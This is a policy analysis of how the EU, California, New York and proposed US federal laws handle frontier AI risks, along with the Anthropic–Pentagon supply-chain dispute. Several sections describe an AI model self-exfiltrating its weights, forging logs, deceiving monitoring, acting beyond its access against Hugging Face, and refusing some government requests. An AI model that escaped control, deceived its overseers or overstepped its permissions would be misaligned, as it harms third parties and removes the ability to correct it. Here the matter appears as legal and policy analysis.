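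Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies only once a model is released would not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, or any model that a company uses only to build later models.

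SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models in-house, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The developer may choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. The office's portal for these reports, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, is already open.

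The revenue test leaves a gap. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not count as large, so it would not have to send California summaries of internal risk, even if it kept its most dangerous model to itself. An American bill drafted in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would have covered more of these companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill's middle tier started at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A start-up with no sales would still have fallen outside that tier.

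European law is less clear about internal models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Signatories to the Code, by contrast, commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The duties therefore probably extend to the period before release if the company eventually sells the model, but may never apply if it keeps the model for internal use.

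### How a company would report an escape

Suppose staff at a large developer discover one Monday that an unreleased model has copied its weights to rented servers abroad. Nobody is hurt.

If the company has signed the EU Code, it must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, because the Code lists "(self-)exfiltration" among serious cybersecurity breaches. The report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident. It might argue that the Act does not apply to a model it never meant to sell. A company that hasn't signed could also argue that the incident was not serious under the Act, whose own definition requires harm such as a death or damage to critical infrastructure.

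In California, a company might not have to tell anyone that its model had escaped. Theft of weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report a harmless escape only if the model had used deception to get around monitoring, the deception had occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and it had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would probably have 15 days to inform the Office of Emergency Services if the model had forged its activity logs, but the duty might not apply if the model had copied itself while nobody was watching.

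The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses the same definition, so it has the same gap. But when an incident qualifies, the developer must report it within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start as soon as the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

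If the escaped model shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, all the definitions would cover the incident. A signatory would have two days to inform the AI Office if the disruption to the hospital was serious and irreversible, and ten days if the death was the only reason for the report. The deadline would be 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If more patients were in imminent danger, both states would require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

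The July break-in resembles the harmless version because nobody was injured, so it is doubtful that SB 53 required a report. The Code's five-day deadline would have run from 20 July, when investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. Reporting deadlines could have done little to shorten the earlier delay, because they run from discovery and OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack. They matter more when a company already knows about an incident, as OpenAI did for weeks with the break-in at the German website.

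The public may learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals once a year from January 2027. New York's annual reports start a year later and go to the governor and leading legislators.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may lock in rules that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm, so the law requires companies to disclose what they know and lets officials check it. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the disclosures being informative, and the injury requirement excludes the near misses from which a regulator could learn with the least harm. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure the government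 receives enough information on serious incidents.

### Who can order a company to stop?

The EU has the strongest powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers commitments in earlier discussions, the European Commission can make them binding. Officials may also demand documents and access to the model for testing, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

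These powers are four months old. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported on them three days before they took effect. They were not yet in force at the time of the July break-in, so the Commission could not have fined anyone then. They are also limited geographically, since keeping an American model off the European market does not stop a laboratory in San Francisco from running it.

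The Code goes further on paper, because its signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The developer judges this itself, using criteria it wrote and justified, although the AI Office can challenge the result.

Neither California nor New York can halt a model for being dangerous. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the rewritten law does not include that ban.

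The fines differ just as much. The EU can fine a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half hour. A fine of that size might embarrass the company, but it would not change a decision about a valuable model.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give the American federal government the power the states lack. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

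| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Set binding standards, block a release, issue emergency orders to halt, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

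The MONITOR Act would reverse the normal order by creating a licensing system, in which a developer must persuade officials before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless officials stepped in, so a model whose dangers they missed would be released. With licensing, officials who lacked information would hold the model back. This protects the public better when the regulator knows less than the company, but any delay by the regulator also delays the product.

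Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. The act would also let the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI research. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI development, the situation that most worries Britain's AI Security Institute. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, like those taken against Hugging Face.

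Its weakness is that most measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency orders would be available almost at once. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it would grow about twelvefold over those 18 months.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined critical safety incidents to include loss of control, without mentioning injury, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That wording would close the gap in the state laws if the revised bill keeps it.

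None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Proposals that month included Senator John Kennedy's AI "kill switch" bill and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of these proposals to advance. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, but to enact a law they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

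Companies are also trying to shape these rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

The White House has begun to supervise developers without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A president can act faster than Congress, but the next president could drop the policy without anyone's approval.

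### Calls for an international limit

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several senior employees of AI companies.

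The organisers suggested examples but left the choice to governments. Their list included AI systems that copy themselves without permission, systems that people cannot immediately shut down, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The call is therefore one of the few documents to cover both autonomous weapons and loss of control with a separate rule for each. A ban on unauthorised copying is the most practical of these examples, since testers can check for such copying before a system is released. With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on any of them.

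The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. The signatories wanted a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be safe and controllable. The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Hinton and Bengio to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

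The statement would be hard to apply as a legal text. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a ban needs a warning threshold well below superintelligence, and the statement does not propose one. It also does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The signatories could fairly answer that a short statement is meant to set a goal and that lawyers can draft the rest.

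A third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the industry. Over 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed it in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. No company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals, and here people at those companies, including their leaders, were asking for help with that problem.

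### The bodies that already exist

Government AI institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises on AI agents, which helps make their tests comparable. The network is much less useful for enforcement because its members cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

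The UN has created a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. Like the UN's climate panel, it summarises research without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against the panel's appointments. Governments can discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can set rules or inspect laboratories, but a shared account of the evidence would help governments agree on where to draw a red line.

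Talks between the United States and China are especially important because their companies build nearly all frontier models. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but issued no joint statement. The clearest result of their contacts is still their agreement later that year that humans should control decisions on nuclear weapons. The two governments might also be able to make a similarly narrow promise on loss of control, such as to warn each other if a model escapes. Neither would have to slow its companies down, and both would want the warning.

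### Cost and lost competition

Opponents of stricter rules argue that they cost money and slow down useful products. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government has actively opposed state laws on frontier AI because it is concerned about the chilling effect of overregulation. In an executive order, Trump told federal agencies to challenge such laws, and DWT considers those of California and New York prime targets.

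The cost argument is weak against the existing state laws. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford to write a safety framework, and several did so before any law required it. The argument is stronger against licensing and government evaluators stationed at companies, because a frontier model earns the most while it is ahead of its rivals, and a delay of a few months could use up much of that lead.

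AEI makes a better case for restraint, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start. A test prescribed in 2025 might be useless on models that recognise when they are being tested. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups answered this kind of argument in a September letter to the Senate, which called for binding government standards because companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. A law can combine the two positions by fixing the outcome, such as requiring that a developer be able to detect and stop its agents within an hour, and leaving the method to engineers.

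The competition argument against these rules is that they will slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. It has some force against a purely American limit on the pace of development, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act. It is much weaker against requirements for incident reports and internal security, because a company that cannot control its own agents gains nothing over China by hiding the fact, and better security also makes its models harder to steal. The EU's rules apply to Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, so they do not favour China there.

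### Could anyone check the promises?

An international limit would fail if governments suspected each other of cheating. Verification looks somewhat easier for training frontier models than for autonomous weapons, where the forbidden part may be a few lines of software in an ordinary drone. Large training runs need large buildings full of special chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in practice. 30,000 of them would take about three months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would use roughly 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

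In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to check what such chips are doing:

1. Governments keep track of who owns large numbers of AI chips, starting from the few factories that make them.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a short code computed from the model weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a record of its training run.
4. Inspectors read the codes from a random sample of chips, and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record matches.

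Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a forbidden training run used 3% of a country's declared chips, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. The developer could also keep its model secret from the inspectors' government if both sides trusted the computers that did the checking, but building such computers is an unsolved engineering problem.

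The scheme has two serious limits. It depends on knowing where the chips are, and millions are already in use without the necessary software, some of them smuggled. It also measures computing power, so it becomes less useful as developers need less of it to train a dangerous model. Counting chips would reveal even less about whether a company had given its agents too much access to its own network, which is how the July incident began. Checking that would take people inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, but Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to admit each other's inspectors to their best laboratories. An agreement could start by having each country use its own inspectors and requiring it to share incident reports, then add chip monitoring as the technology matures.

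## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

None of the new AI laws covers disputes in which a government wants to use a model in ways its developer forbids. Such a dispute arose when Anthropic refused to let the American armed forces use its model Claude for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by declaring the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026.

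### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

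That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

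The phrase "all lawful uses" can cover weapons that select their own targets, because American law does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive only requires senior officials to review most of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into all the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept |
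| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures it is reviewing |
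| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation it is reviewing |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. At the February meeting, Hegseth had also threatened to do the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

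The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Both sides agree that Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

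### Why the two rulings differ

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, to review decisions under one of them, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, an older law on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
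| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition. By then, the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are therefore compatible on the wording of the two laws.

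The two rulings conflict over the Pentagon's motives. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years without trouble, and that Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the Pentagon had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violates the constitutional right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but held that the Pentagon had acted because of the rejected contract term.

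The evidence partly supports both. Hegseth had threatened the designation in advance if Anthropic did not sign, so the refusal mattered. But the refusal does not explain why he then forbade every military contractor to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. Only Lin ruled on that order, and she found that he had no legal authority for it.

The practical result is a partial blacklist. A company that makes fighter jet engines can apparently use Claude to write its advertising, but not in its work for the Pentagon.

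### "What Anthropic does, not why"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these restrictions had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. They read the 2018 law as covering any person who may manipulate a product so as to "deny" its use. Because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the law does not require a bad motive and well-meant restrictions count too.

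Anthropic had replied that it cannot switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". A military that wants up-to-date models has to keep accepting new ones from the same developer.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she argued that it refers to deliberate subversion by deception. On her reading, the law does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

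CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". That definition would cover every AI developer, because they all decide in training what their models will refuse. The 2018 law refers to "any person" where the older one refers to "an adversary". This is the majority's best textual point, but the change widens the range of people the law covers, not obviously the range of acts. Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better.

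Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind contradict the court's dictionary definitions. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for that forecast. The court had not decided on the request when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the September ruling stands in the meantime.

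### The case that developer influence is a danger

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, supplied the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit, against 15 for Anthropic. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises it. Together with Michael's memorandum, the argument runs:

1. Officials who answer to the president and the voters should decide how the armed forces fight.
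2. A supplier that can withhold or alter a model, or attach conditions to its use, gains a share in those decisions.
3. The model could then fail the forces in the middle of a war, even if the supplier never intended sabotage.
4. The forces cannot rule this out beforehand, because nobody fully understands how a model will behave.
5. The government should therefore rely only on suppliers that permit every lawful use.

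Anthropic accepts the first premise. Amodei wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The second premise combines contractual and operational influence. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow it, because the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the ban by technical means. However, Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. If his account is right, this is the best evidence for the premise, since commanders would not want to ask a company for permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

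The other kind of influence comes from training. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the Pentagon did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. To change anything, the company must train a new model, which outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. So Anthropic could not sabotage Claude halfway through a battle. But an unchanged model can still refuse a request at a bad moment. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency that was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military unit under fire might not have time to wait for a fix.

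The fourth premise is well supported. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every rival model is also a black box, which weakens the conclusion. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause removes a legal restriction but doesn't change the technical risk, because the developer still trains the model and the model may still refuse or fail.

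The argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin also accepted as the Pentagon's right, but it gives much less support to punishing the former supplier.

### The case that it is a safeguard

Anthropic's side of the argument has a different starting point:

1. The developer trained and tested the model, so it knows where the model is likely to fail.
2. Today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person deciding.
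3. The law permits some of these uses anyway, so a lawful use may still be unsafe.
4. A company may decline to supply its product for uses that it considers unsafe.
5. A developer's limits on military use are therefore a legitimate safeguard.

The first premise is only partly right. Anthropic knows Claude's general weaknesses, but the Pentagon runs its own evaluations and knows far more about the conditions in which it would use the model. A sensible decision would require both kinds of knowledge.

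There is decent evidence for the second premise, at least for language models. Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their advice on a crisis when asked the same question again, though this is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise a howitzer. Amodei's public statement referred to what "today's technology" can do, so if reliability is the reason for the ban, better test results should eventually persuade Anthropic to lift it. But the company also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that better test results would not resolve. It would help if Anthropic said which reason is decisive and what test results would be good enough.

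Few people dispute the fourth premise for a single company in a competitive market. It becomes more troubling when only a handful of companies can build frontier models. If all of them refused the same use, their unelected executives would in effect be setting defence policy. Congress could address this by writing the limits into law. That would also be better for anyone who agrees with Anthropic's limits, because a contract term protects the public only while the company wants to keep it and the customer cannot go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

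#### Limits on use and the power to correct

Both arguments fail to distinguish a developer's limits on how its model is used from its power to correct the model. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a limit on use meant to preserve human control over force, while a power to correct the model preserves the developer's control.

The evidence that helped Anthropic in California shows that it had given up most of its control as a developer. A company that cannot reach an installed model cannot interfere with a battle, which should reassure commanders, but it also cannot fix a dangerous flaw in that copy. The Pentagon would have to notice the flaw, take the model out of service and wait for a replacement.

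Under a workable compromise, Anthropic would disclose which requests it has trained the model to refuse, the armed forces would test each version against that list, and nobody would replace a version in service without the forces' consent. This would address the Pentagon's fear, stated in a court filing, that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". It would not settle whether the Pentagon may use Claude in autonomous weapons, which is a disagreement about policy.

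### What Google and OpenAI chose

Google faced a similar decision in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest. In June, the company announced it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It continued other work for the military.

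After Google withdrew from Maven, other companies took over the work, including Palantir, whose Maven software US forces used against Iran in 2026. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the blog post explaining the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, Google's Gemini was the first model on it.

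Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and no law prevented the company from dropping it. But the 2018 protest showed that employees can influence a developer's military policy, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change in policy would not loosen the restriction. A few days later, it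 also announced extra wording against domestic surveillance.

This restriction is weaker than Anthropic's because it largely repeats what the Pentagon already required of itself. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

OpenAI kept some technical influence. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared employees involved. If that description is accurate, OpenAI has more power over a model in military use than Anthropic had over Claude, and the Pentagon accepted this. The Pentagon therefore seems to have objected more to a developer reserving the right to refuse than to a developer being able to affect a military model.
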